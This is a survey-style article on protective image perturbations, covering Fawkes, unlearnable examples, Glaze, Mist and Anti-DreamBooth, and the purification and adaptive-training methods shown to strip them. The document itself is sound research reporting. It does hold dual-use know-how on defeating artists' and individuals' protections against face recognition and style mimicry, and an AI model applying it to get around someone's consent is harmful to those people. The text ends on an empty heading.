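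## Face cloaks and unlearnable training images

In July 2020, researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a free program that cloaks people's photos before they post them. By April 2021, people had downloaded it 500,000 times. Its users want any face recogniser trained on their cloaked photos to fail to recognise them in ordinary photos taken later by strangers or security cameras. They don't control those photos, so the cloak can only work through the recogniser's training.

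### Giving a recogniser the wrong face

Face recognisers rely on a feature extractor, a network that turns a photo into a list of numbers, called features, in such a way that photos of one person get similar numbers. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, compute the cloak by moving those numbers towards another person's:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x\oplus\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<\rho$$

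Here $\Phi$ is the extractor, $x$ the user's photo, $x_T$ a photo of someone else, and $x\oplus\delta$ the cloaked photo. $\rho$ limits a score of visible difference instead of individual pixel values. Fawkes chooses the other person by drawing some identities at random from a public collection and taking the one whose features are furthest from the user's.

Suppose Alice posts only cloaked photos. The recogniser then links her name to features that aren't hers. A new, clean photo shows her real features, which the recogniser hasn't linked to her name, so it returns the name of the person with the closest features. This only works if other people's features are close to hers. When the recogniser included two people, it misidentified 68% of clean photos of the cloaked user; with more than six people, it misidentified over 99%.

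Shan and colleagues also uploaded 50 cloaked photos of one of their co-authors to three commercial services and tested them with 32 clean ones. Microsoft's service failed to recognize the co-author in 100% of the clean photos, Amazon's in 34%, and Face++ in 0%. They then recomputed the cloaks on a surrogate that had gone through adversarial training, in which a network is trained on deliberately perturbed pictures to make it less sensitive to small changes. With those cloaks, all three services failed every time.

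The paper reports that blurring and added noise did not help the recogniser. JPEG compression reduced the protection, but it reduced the recogniser's accuracy on everyone else more. These tests assumed that the recogniser's owner knew exactly which extractor the user had. A cloak works best on the extractor it was computed for, so in one respect this assumption favours the cloak, although Shan and colleagues called such an owner the strongest possible opponent. When the recogniser used a different extractor with much more adversarial training than the user's, protection fell to 64%. Protection also fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photos in the training set were uncloaked.

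LowKey, a web tool from January 2021, works on the same principle and transfers better. *LowKey* (2021) warns that "specially engineered robust systems" may get around it.

### Noise that a classifier learns in place of the picture

Fawkes misplaces one person. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, tried to make pictures useless for training altogether. Most perturbations raise a model's error, and theirs lowers it:

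$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the training error of a classifier with weights $\theta$ on a picture $x$ with label $y$. The software trains a surrogate classifier for a few steps, adjusts the noise to lower the surrogate's error, and repeats until hardly any error remains. A network changes its weights only in response to error, so it learns nothing from a picture that produces none.

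Adding separate noise of at most 8/255 per pixel to each CIFAR-10 training image cut a standard network's accuracy on clean test images from 94.77% to 19.93%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Using one shared noise pattern per class cut it to 16.42%.

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) offers a simpler explanation of why this works. The noise from several such methods was linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the pixel changes is enough to tell which class a picture belongs to. Artificial noise with this property, made without any of the optimisation above, also worked and was ten times faster to make. The network learns the noise because it is easier to use for predicting the label than the object is. Test pictures lack the noise, and the network has learned little else it can use to classify them.

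This also explains why noise that raises error can make images unlearnable too, if it is consistent within a class. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) aimed each class's noise at a chosen wrong class. A face recogniser trained on the altered photos was right on only 8% of clean photos of the protected people, half the rate with Huang and colleagues' noise.

In their own face test, Huang and colleagues protected 50 of 10,575 people. The recogniser correctly identified 16% of clean photos of those 50 people and 86% of clean photos of everyone else. However, when they used the same network to judge whether two photos showed the same person, it still did well on the protected people, because it had learned from the other 10,525 what distinguishes faces in general. Large recognition systems mostly work by comparing features in this way, so the 16% accuracy makes the protection look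 stronger than it would be in practice.

Mixing in clean data has a similar effect. With 80% of CIFAR-10 protected, the network reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% when it trained on the clean 20% alone. The protected images added little, as intended, but the trainer still got a good classifier.

### Photos that nobody can cloak again

Shan and colleagues expected cloaks to keep pace as recognisers improved. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that cloaks can't keep up, because a photo keeps the cloak it had when someone scraped it.

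They describe the problem as a game in rounds. In each round, users post newly cloaked photos, and the trainer adds them to everything collected before. If the trainer discovers in round 10 a method that resists the cloaks of round 3, the trainer can build the recogniser from photos up to round 3 and ignore all later ones. A better cloak in round 11 protects only photos the trainer no longer needs, since a recogniser trained on someone's face at 20 still works at 30. So the round 3 cloak has to defeat every recogniser anyone builds for a decade or more, including those whose builders have studied it.

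The test used photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, all of one celebrity's training photos were cloaked, and the recogniser matched each clean test photo to the training photo with the most similar features. Results were averaged over 20 cloaked users. An ordinary recogniser got 55 to 77% of their test photos wrong, against 8% for unprotected users, so the cloaks worked at first.

The researchers then tested a trainer who adapts to the cloaks. Anyone can run Fawkes and LowKey, so they cloaked the photos of 265 of the celebrities and trained the extractor to treat the clean and cloaked versions as the same person. Among users outside that group, the error for people with cloaks was no higher than for anyone else. They also trained a detector on 25 people's photos to tell cloaked photos from clean ones, and it was right on 99.8% of photos of 20 other people.

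A trainer who waits for newer recognition models doesn't need to know anything about the cloaks. The original Fawkes raised the error substantially only on its own surrogate, the model used to design its cloaks. Version 1.0, from April 2021, fooled its new surrogate every time and several older extractors fairly often, but failed against MagFace, a recogniser published a month earlier. When half of a user's photos carried the old cloak and half the new one, even the new surrogate's error was only 6%, so upgrading didn't protect people who had used the first version. LowKey fooled MagFace but largely failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that the researchers had adapted to faces. That model got 16% of LowKey users' photos wrong, and its accuracy without cloaking was 92%.

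They found the same decay outside face recognition. Perturbations with a budget of 16/255, computed on four image classifiers from around 2015, cut those classifiers' top-five accuracy from 93% to zero. On the same perturbed images, a network from December 2015 scored only 36%, while one from October 2020 scored 86%, though nobody had trained it to resist the perturbations.

The paper acknowledges that its experiments were limited to curated photos, already cropped to the face, and to one cloaking user at a time. Its argument hardly depends on these conditions. It requires that a scraper keeps old photos and that a later recogniser happens to resist the old cloak, and for both tools such a recogniser appeared in under a year. The argument would fail for a cloak that worked against all future models, but nobody can test for that in advance. It also doesn't cover people who alter their appearance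 when the camera sees them, for example with printed glasses, because the recogniser's owner has to choose a model first and the wearer can then adapt to it.

Even a perfect cloak would have come too late for most people, who already had uncloaked photos online. In these tests, one uncloaked photo among the cloaked ones greatly weakened the protection, and a trainer can choose to use only photos posted before the first cloaking tool existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that only legislation can help, and they worry that cloaks do harm by encouraging cautious people to post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

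### Compression, augmentation and purifiers

Time is less of a problem for unlearnable images, because a dataset's owner can protect all of them before releasing any. But the trainer can process the images before training, and processing that takes little compute often removes the protection.

According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), the random flips and crops of routine training barely affect the noise, but harsher treatment can weaken it. Huang and colleagues raised accuracy back to 58.51% with the best of four augmentation methods. JPEG compression can restore more. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) took pictures carrying Huang and colleagues' noise, compressed them at quality 10 and filtered out their fine detail. A network trained on the result reached 81.93%, compared with 82.24% for clean pictures treated the same way, so none of the protection was left. However,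 such heavy compression lowers accuracy on clean pictures by about twelve points.

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) studies image generators that people adapt to a new subject, and shows how compression changes a perturbation. Before compression, the pixel changes clustered around two values, one at each end of the allowed range. After JPEG compression at quality 25, they followed a single bell curve around zero, like random error. Converting images to greyscale instead removes any pattern that consists of differences between the colour channels.

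Trainers can also search for augmentations automatically, but the usual search tends to keep the noise, because it selects transformations that lower the training error and the noise lowers it too. To avoid this, *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) gives the search an adversarial objective. It borrows from UEraser, an earlier method that makes several altered copies of each picture and trains on the hardest one.

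Adversarial training discourages the network from relying on the shortcut by making small pixel patterns unreliable during training. It worked against Huang and colleagues' noise. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) then introduced noise that keeps the error low even during adversarial training, but according to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, such noise fails once the trainer's perturbations are allowed to be more than half as large as the hider's.

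Finally, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested several learned purifiers on CIFAR-10 in *BridgePure*. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test pictures; a network trained on clean pictures reached 94.0%.

| Trainer's countermeasure | Error-minimising noise | Robust error-minimising noise | Noise aimed at a wrong class | One altered pixel per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 21.0 | 9.5 | 13.7 |
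| Adversarial training | 83.9 | 85.5 | 81.8 | 9.6 |
| D-VAE (autoencoder) | 88.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 89.5 |
| AVATAR (diffusion) | 88.5 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| LE-JCDP (diffusion) | 90.7 | 90.4 | 91.6 | 58.6 |

Adversarial training does nothing against the method in the last column because it prepares a network for small changes to every pixel, and that method makes a large change to one pixel. Someone hiding a signal can therefore still choose one that defeats a particular tool.

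The diffusion results somewhat overstate how well a trainer could do in practice. AVATAR used a diffusion model trained on 50,000 clean pictures from the same dataset, and someone who has those hardly needs the protected ones. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023), which introduced the method in the last row, makes the same criticism of AVATAR, though Wang and colleagues note that the paper's own model also needed 10,000 clean pictures. A test on faces is more realistic because the purifier, DiffPure, used a diffusion model trained on a different collection of faces. It raised accuracy from 1.72% to 86.54% for error-minimising noise, compared with 87.84% for clean photos.

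### Removers trained on the hider's own tool

Like Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' adaptive trainer, Wang and colleagues' own method, BridgePure, relies on the fact that anyone can run a public cloaking tool. BridgePure cleans the pictures, whereas the earlier method retrained the recogniser.

The trainer collects a few unprotected pictures of the right kind, such as photos from before the owner began cloaking, and runs them through the protection tool. The trainer then fits a diffusion bridge model to the resulting pairs, each made up of a clean picture $x$ and its protected version $\mathcal{P}(x)$. A bridge model learns to turn one given picture into another, here $\mathcal{P}(x)$ into $x$, rather than starting from pure noise. Since every step also takes the protected picture as input, the model doesn't have to invent detail, and car wheels and lights that DiffPure blurred came out sharp.

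With 500 pairs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose above 93% for seven of nine kinds of noise. With 4,000 pairs, it was between 92.9% and 93.9% for all nine. For one simple kind of noise, 100 pairs were enough to reach 93% on CIFAR-10 but gave only 50% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Wang and colleagues report the best result from four settings each time, so these figures apply to a trainer who chooses the right settings.

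A control experiment added 500 clean pictures to the protected training set without purification, to check that the pairs mattered and not just the extra clean pictures. Averaged over the nine kinds of noise, this gave 49.3%, against 91.9% for BridgePure.

BridgePure may be more than a trainer needs for an individual's face. Wang and colleagues' face experiment used at least 500 pairs from 100 people, or about five clean photos each, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had already achieved most of the same effect with one per person. BridgePure matters more for large collections, where the leaked pictures are a tiny share of what the trainer wants. It also worked on paintings with style cloaks, using five or ten leaked pairs.

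The remover has to match the tool that added the noise and the kind of picture. A remover trained on CIFAR-100 pairs raised CIFAR-10 accuracy above 90% for only two kinds of noise, and one trained on CIFAR-10 pairs left CIFAR-100 accuracy below 60% for all nine. Varying the noise at random did not prevent removal when Wang and colleagues tested a tool that applied one of five kinds to each picture. The mixture protected poorly even before removal, leaving accuracy at 61.6%, and a remover trained on 500 pairs restored it to 93.1%.

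Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which each user's cloak depends on a separate secret, so that pairs from one user reveal little about another user's cloak. They call its design an open problem and note that it would still fail against a trainer who waits. Wang and colleagues recommend that cloaking services check who owns a picture before protecting it. That could work for a web service but not for a program that runs on the user's own computer, where nobody would check ownership.

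### What the provable versions guarantee

*DiffUE* (2026) credits a 2024 certification framework with formal guarantees of unlearnability, and "provably unlearnable examples" are noise designed to score well under it. The certificate puts a ceiling on the test accuracy of classifiers whose weights lie within a set distance of a reference classifier trained on the protected data. It covers small differences between training runs and small weight changes made afterwards to recover accuracy, but not processing the pictures before training, because the resulting weights may be far from the reference. In Cai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a network trained on pictures with the provable noise reached 2.62% accuracy. When a filter removed the pictures' fine detail before training, accuracy rose to 56.23%, not far below the 63.20% from clean pictures with the same filter.

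Adversarial training also gives the trainer a guarantee. Suppose the hider changed no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. A network that correctly classifies every picture within $\epsilon$ of the protected one must then also classify the original correctly, since the original is one of those pictures. The network's error on the originals can therefore be no larger than its worst-case error around the protected copies, which adversarial training with budget $\epsilon$ tries to reduce. This limit is useless if training never gets the worst-case error down, so noise that resists adversarial training has to work by keeping that error high.

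### Noise across the whole spectrum

FUSE, by Cai and colleagues, is the strongest recent method for making the noise survive preprocessing. They trace the failures above to noise that sits mostly in a picture's fine detail, which filters and JPEG discard. FUSE trains a small network to produce the noise. Each training step deletes a random band of spatial frequencies from the perturbed picture, and the remaining bands must still keep the surrogate's error low. Another term in the objective rewards noise that spreads its energy over many frequencies. Accuracy after filtering was 57.35% without the random deletion and 10.13% with it.

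The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, in percent. The filter removes the finer half of the frequency range, and the JPEG columns include it.

| Training pictures | Unprocessed | Filter | JPEG 90 | JPEG 50 | JPEG 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66 | 90.41 | 87.90 | 86.09 | 82.24 |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42 | 23.56 | 25.48 | 69.07 | 81.93 |
| Linearly separable noise | 13.54 | 54.16 | 57.48 | 76.57 | 82.03 |
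| Provably unlearnable | 10.62 | 23.60 | 23.76 | 31.73 | 54.84 |
| FUSE | 9.41 | 10.13 | 10.98 | 25.41 | 54.56 |

The filter column doesn't quite fit their diagnosis, since on CIFAR-10 filtering weakened error-minimising noise only a little, while JPEG weakened it a great deal. The paper describes its JPEG results as near random guessing. That is true of the last row at quality 90 but not at quality 10, where accuracy is more than five times the guessing rate and no better for the hider than the provable version's. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with larger pictures, FUSE did keep accuracy below 10% at every JPEG quality.

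FUSE also remained effective against D-VAE (12.23%) and adversarial training (10.80%). The adversarial training result is surprising because the noise stays within 8/255. Either the trainer used a smaller budget than that, or the training failed to reduce the worst-case error. The experiment would be worth repeating at several budgets.

Cai and colleagues did not test FUSE against diffusion purifiers or a remover like BridgePure, and they leave adaptive defences to future work. Such a remover would probably work well, because FUSE is a fixed function from picture to noise. Its generator takes microseconds per picture, so anyone with access to it could quickly make thousands of pairs of clean and protected pictures to train the remover.

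Cai and colleagues' test on CLIP also counts against the protection. CLIP classified 79.21% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly before any further training. Adapting its last layers on clean pictures raised this to 90.52%. Adapting them on FUSE pictures, which are designed to prevent learning, still raised it by seven points, to 86.24%. The older kinds of noise lowered accuracy by less than one point compared with clean pictures.

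## Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against noise and upscaling

In March 2023, a University of Chicago group that included several people behind Fawkes released Glaze, a free program for cloaking artworks. Its users fear style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes an image generator on an artist's pictures and then uses it to draw anything in that artist's style. Mimicry takes far less data than building a face recogniser, which needs a large dataset. One artwork can be enough, according to *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Two other tools from 2023, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, interfere with the same kind of fine-tuning.

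The person who preprocesses the images usually also trains the model, looks at the results and tries again if they are poor. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) call this person the forger in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*. They report that the protection tools have been downloaded more than a million times.

### What each tool attacks

Glaze first picks a style $T$ that differs clearly from the artist's, such as abstract painting for a charcoal portrait. An existing style-transfer model, $\Omega$, repaints the artwork $x$ in that style. Glaze then looks for a perturbation that gives the original nearly the same latent as the repainted version:

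$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(\Omega(x,T))\big\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x)<p$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the generator's image encoder, and $p$ limits the visible difference (0.07 by default). People still see a charcoal portrait, but the generator trains on something close to the latent of an abstract painting. *Glaze* (2023), which introduced the tool, describes the intended result as a model that responds to requests for the artist's style with art in a recognisably different one. Fawkes used the same idea on faces.

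Mist also pushes the latent towards a different picture, and combines this with AdvDM's aim of raising the denoising network's error. Anti-DreamBooth works only on the denoiser. Fine-tuning lowers the denoiser's error on the forger's pictures, so the hider wants a perturbation that keeps the error high even after fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\eta}\;\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\|_2^2$$

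Here $z_t$ is the latent of the cloaked picture with noise $\epsilon$ added, $c$ is the text prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise. The inner minimum represents the forger's fine-tuning. Solving the problem exactly would take far too long, so the software approximates the solution by training a surrogate on a mixture of clean and half-finished cloaked pictures. Anti-DreamBooth was meant to prevent fake photos of people, but Hönig and colleagues found that it also disrupts style mimicry.

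*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) repeats an explanation from earlier work for why a high error spoils the pictures that the model generates later. According to this explanation, the model learns during fine-tuning to correct for the errors the perturbation causes, and it keeps applying that correction when it generates new pictures, where there are no such errors to cancel.

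Glaze's makers asked people whether forged images successfully copied an artist's style. Forgeries succeeded in 96% of cases when based on unprotected art and in 6% when based on Glazed art. According to Glaze's website, the protection also withstands screenshots, cropping, resizing, compression, added noise and the other methods it lists that a forger might try.

### IMPRESS and the reply from Chicago

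Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, noticed that a Glazed painting changes visibly when a diffusion model takes it in and reconstructs it, while an uncloaked painting comes back almost the same. A Monet that Glaze had pushed towards Cubism came back looking more Cubist. They used this to clean pictures, by searching for one that looks like the cloaked picture and also survives the round trip:

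$$\min_{x'}\;\big\|x'-\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x'))\big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x',x_{c})-\Delta,\,0\big)$$

$x_c$ is the cloaked picture, $x'$ the cleaned one and $\mathcal{D}$ the decoder. The first term measures how much $x'$ changes when it is encoded and decoded, and the second penalises visible difference from $x_c$ beyond $\Delta$.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 24 pictures per artist and used a CLIP-based classifier to sort the generated images into 39 genres. A forgery counted as a success if the artist's genre was among the top three guesses. The success rate was 90.8% with clean training pictures, 42.5% with Glazed ones and 87.0% with Glazed pictures cleaned by IMPRESS. They also compared IMPRESS with simpler processing, using a second classifier built on a diffusion model. By this measure, Glaze reduced the success rate to 42.9%. JPEG compression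 at quality 15 raised it to 67.6%, halving the pictures' size and enlarging them again raised it to 68.0%, and IMPRESS raised it to 82.3%. Heavy noise without denoising did not raise it (40.9%).

They then tried to build a cloak that would resist IMPRESS by adding the round-trip error to Glaze's objective. With the best weighting, forgers succeeded 40.8% of the time before cleaning and 81.9% after. With a much heavier weighting, the cloak hardly worked, and forgers succeeded 77.1% of the time even without cleaning. Resisting IMPRESS seems to conflict with cloaking, because a latent that decodes into the artist's painting has to represent that painting, and Glaze works by making it represent a different one.

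The Glaze group, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), ran the IMPRESS code and disputed its results in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. They pointed out that the tests used famous historical painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles Stable Diffusion had already learned. When they repeated the experiment with two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, the forged images contained many artefacts. So did forgeries of Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, two historical painters whose paintings have smooth surfaces. IMPRESS also blurred the pictures it cleaned.

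They also objected to the CLIP measure, because a very poor Cubist forgery still counts as Cubist. The objection is good, but IMPRESS had taken the measure from the Glaze paper, and the group had stopped using it only two months before. Their evidence was a handful of side-by-side pictures from four artists, with no count of successes, so it could show that IMPRESS sometimes fails but not how often.

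### The user study by Hönig and colleagues

Hönig and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, avoided both problems by using people as judges and including living artists. They chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones whose work was unlikely to feature much in the generator's training data. They cloaked 18 pictures by each artist with Glaze 1.1.1, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, at settings chosen to maximize protection. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the pictures and generated images for ten prompts, such as an astronaut riding a horse.

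Some forgers in the study first cleaned the pictures in one of four ways. The simplest was to add a little Gaussian noise. The second was DiffPure, running on Stable Diffusion XL. The third was IMPRESS++, a more elaborate version of IMPRESS that needs the generator's weights. The fourth, noisy upscaling, adds Gaussian noise and then runs Stable Diffusion's upscaler. A "naive" forger did no cleaning. Combined with the three tools, these five treatments make 15 scenarios.

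Noisy upscaling is a small change to a test by Glaze's makers, who had compressed a picture with JPEG, upscaled it, and found that the protection held. Hönig and colleagues saw that the upscaler magnified the JPEG artefacts instead of removing them. The upscaler had been trained on pictures with Gaussian noise, so they added that noise to the picture instead of compressing it.

For each prompt, five annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, compared the forgery with one made from the same artist's *unprotected* pictures. Separate groups of questions covered image quality and closeness to the artist's style. The success rate for an artist in one scenario is

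$$\frac{1}{10\cdot 5}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{\text{annotators}}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{forgery from protected art preferred}\big].$$

A rate of 50% means that annotators couldn't tell the two apart, and a rate near 0% means the protection worked. Glaze's original figures imply a success rate of at most 10% on this scale, because annotators would prefer a forgery made from protected art only if it succeeded (6% of the time) or if the forgery made from unprotected art failed (4% of the time).

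Without any cleaning, forgeries from Glazed art won 30% of comparisons. Hönig and colleagues think the cause was their fine-tuning script, a standard one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It used a different library, model and settings from the Glaze group's script, and was not designed to get around a cloak.

Noisy upscaling was the best single method, with a median success rate across artists above 40% for each of the three tools. It worked about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%), which answers the main objection to IMPRESS. Noise alone and DiffPure also weakened the protections considerably, and IMPRESS++ had no clear advantage even though it needs the model weights. When annotators picked the best of the four forgeries for each prompt, forgeries made from protected art beat the unprotected baseline for all three tools, though this comparison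 favours the forger, who gets four attempts while the baseline gets one.

Each artist's rate in a scenario is based on 50 votes per question, so chance can move it by about 7 points. A rate of 40% for one artist is therefore little evidence that any protection remains. On average, a little protection probably remained, since the medians and both group averages for noisy upscaling were below 50%. Some artists kept much more protection than others, and cleaning tended to work least well for artists whose style the model copied badly even from unprotected pictures. In many of the comparisons where every vote went against noisy upscaling, neither image matched the artist's style.

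The annotators were not artists, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to help with a study of the tools' weaknesses. They argue that ordinary viewers' judgments still matter because these viewers might buy forged work. This is reasonable if the concern is lost sales, but less so if an artist worries that colleagues will mistake a forgery for their work. The study also covers only ten artists and one generator, and Glaze and Mist both released version 2.0 after it ended. Hönig and colleagues tested their methods against the new versions too and found that these protected similarly poorly.

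### Glaze 2.1

Hönig and colleagues told the toolmakers about their results before publishing. Glaze's team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They argued that the method works by discarding the artist's own pixels along with the cloak, so removing more of the cloak also removes more of the style, with the most damage to faces, textured art and high-contrast art. They later ran Hönig and colleagues' code in place of their own version and got better pictures, so their first tests had overstated the damage.

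*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly describes art with flat colour as most at risk, because perturbations there are easy to remove, whereas texture hides them and makes them hard for a purifier to separate out. This reverses the result with IMPRESS, which did worst on smooth paintings. The difference is probably that IMPRESS adds a further perturbation and has to get a smooth surface exactly right, while an upscaler only has to fill one in, which is easy.

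The Glaze team released Glaze 2.1 with changes aimed at noisy upscaling. They say it protects better than earlier versions, but that protection varies considerably between artists and is weakest for clear colours, smooth surfaces and styles the generator can already imitate well, such as anime. They support this with example pictures but report no success rates. Glaze's code isn't public, so outside groups can't easily check these claims, and several large 2025 and 2026 comparisons of cloaks omit Glaze.

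### Optimising a cloak through the purifier

A hider who expects purification could include it in the optimisation, as some already do for resizing and compression. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023) tried this for both kinds of processing in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?*

They first optimised AdvDM cloaks over random blurring, colour changes and similar operations. They measured the result with FID, which compares generated pictures with real ones and falls as the forgeries improve. The score was 424.7 with cloaked face photos and 119.8 with clean ones. After JPEG compression, it fell to 129.8 for the ordinary cloak and 137.1 for the one optimised over random changes, so the extra optimisation added almost no protection.

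Next they put DiffPure inside the optimisation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|<\rho}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(\mathrm{denoise}(\mathrm{diffuse}(\mathcal{E}(x+\delta),t^*)),\,t\big)\big\|^2$$

At each step the software adds noise, removes it, and works back through the whole process to adjust the perturbation. The resulting cloaks were considerably weaker than ordinary AdvDM cloaks, and DiffPure still removed them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a cloak against a generator is less stable than an attack on a classifier, which only has to change a label.

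Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*. They purified clean and cloaked pictures many times, and the results differed from one another far more than the cloaked pictures differed from the clean ones. A perturbation tuned to one random outcome is therefore poorly matched to the next.

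People who hide signals in pictures sometimes avoid computing gradients through a preprocessing step by treating the step as if it left the picture unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows why this shortcut works for blurring and JPEG but not for diffusion purifiers, which noticeably change even clean pictures. The paper also found that purifiers mostly smooth the perturbation until it has little effect, and seldom restore the original.

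Zhao and colleagues also built a better purifier, GrIDPure, which suits large pictures with fine detail. It divides a 512 by 512 picture into nine overlapping squares of 256 by 256 and assembles a tenth from the four corners. It adds a little noise to each square, denoises it, averages the overlaps and blends the result with the picture it started from. It repeats these steps several times. GrIDPure kept pictures much closer to the originals than DiffPure did, with a PSNR of about 30.6 decibels compared with 22 to 23 for DiffPure. Fine-tuned generators learned successfully from the cleaned pictures, including ones that had been cloaked with Glaze. GrIDPure works better on photos and modern styles than on oil paintings, whose texture it partly removes.

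The same paper supports Hönig and colleagues' point about fine-tuning scripts, because the cloak's effect depended on the forger's method, which an artist can't choose. An improved version of AdvDM raised FID from 136 to 294 when the forger used textual inversion, which learns only a new word for the subject and leaves the image generator unchanged. When the forger used LoRA, a popular method that adds small adjustable layers to the model, FID was 101 with cloaked photos and 120 with clean ones, so the cloak gave no protection.

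### Cloaks built to resist purification

Yang and colleagues attacked the purifier itself rather than trying to get an ordinary cloak through it. They found this harder than attacking Stable Diffusion because the purifier works directly on pixels and so has no image encoder, the part most cloaks exploit. Its weights also stay fixed, so there is no training to disrupt, and it adds so little noise that the picture's overall structure never changes, which leaves only fine detail to interfere with.

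AntiPure adds two terms to the usual goal of raising the denoiser's error. One makes the purifier leave extra fine detail in every small patch of the image. The other pushes the purifier's noise estimates at different noise levels closer together, so that it removes the wrong amount of noise at each stage.

AntiPure was tested on photos of faces that were purified with GrIDPure before fine-tuning. The table shows how closely a face recogniser matched the generated faces to the real person, with lower scores meaning more protection. Faces generated after fine-tuning on unprotected, unpurified photos scored 0.694.

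| GrIDPure passes | Anti-DreamBooth | AntiPure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.602 | 0.636 |
| 20 | 0.635 | 0.627 |
| 30 | 0.647 | 0.608 |
| 40 | 0.639 | 0.599 |

More purification mostly weakened Anti-DreamBooth and strengthened AntiPure, which was designed to do this. But the effect is small, and the person is still recognisable after a drop from 0.694 to 0.599. Some of that drop may come from the purifier itself, which can't be ruled out without a score for unprotected photos put through GrIDPure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AntiPure can't hide a person's identity, and aim instead for visible flaws that help people spot a fake. They also assume that the hider has the purifier's weights, but a forger could use a different purifier.

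Park and colleagues used a different approach. Their protective diffusion model (PDM) is a generator that makes a cloak for any picture in about one second. They first trained it to imitate cloaks made by ordinary optimisation, then rewarded it directly for disrupting a surrogate. The reward is based on the residual $r_p$, the difference between the noise the surrogate predicts for a cloaked picture and the noise actually added. It measures how far $r_p$ extends in a fixed direction $r_t$, which comes from a chosen target picture:

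$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{\langle r_p,\,r_t\rangle}{\|r_t\|_2}$$

Every cloaked picture then causes errors in the same direction, so fine-tuning learns one consistent wrong correction. Before computing each reward, the software applies random JPEG compression, resizing or noise, or leaves the picture unchanged. The hider does the extra work for this robustness only once, during training.

The table shows how similar the forged images were to the artist's own work, for ten artists with four pictures each and a budget of 12/255. Lower scores mean more protection. Park and colleagues left Mist out of this test because its scores closely follow PhotoGuard's. MetaCloak is a cloak optimised over random transformations, one picture at a time.

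| Processing before fine-tuning | No cloak | PhotoGuard | Anti-DreamBooth | MetaCloak | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.252 | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.145 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.398 | 0.445 | 0.398 | 0.393 | 0.280 |
| Reduction to half size | 0.375 | 0.400 | 0.367 | 0.315 | 0.278 |
| WebP, quality 75 | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.281 |
| Noisy upscaling | 0.402 | 0.395 | 0.390 | 0.399 | 0.400 |
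| Redrawing with FLUX | 0.362 | 0.356 | 0.377 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

PDM kept about a third to a half of its effect after light processing, even with WebP, a compression format not used in its training. The older cloaks lost nearly all of their effect after JPEG compression. Without the random processing in its reward, PDM's score after JPEG was 0.363, so the random processing accounts for most of the gain. PDM was also the only cloak to protect faces on SDXL, a later generator with a different image encoder. It lowered the similarity score from 0.662 to 0.461, while the score was 0.685 or higher with the other cloaks.

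None of this helps in the last two rows. After noisy upscaling, art protected with PDM scored about the same as unprotected art, as did faces (0.411 with PDM and 0.408 without). Park and colleagues suggest including such purifiers in the training reward, which is feasible when training happens only once, but they don't know whether it would work. Zhao and colleagues' result with DiffPure is a reason to doubt that it would.

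Purifiers have improved too. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao and colleagues describe EditorClean, which restored fine-tuning on pictures cloaked with Mist or PhotoGuard. For art styles, though, they relied on the CLIP measure that the Glaze group had rejected.

### Which artworks keep some protection

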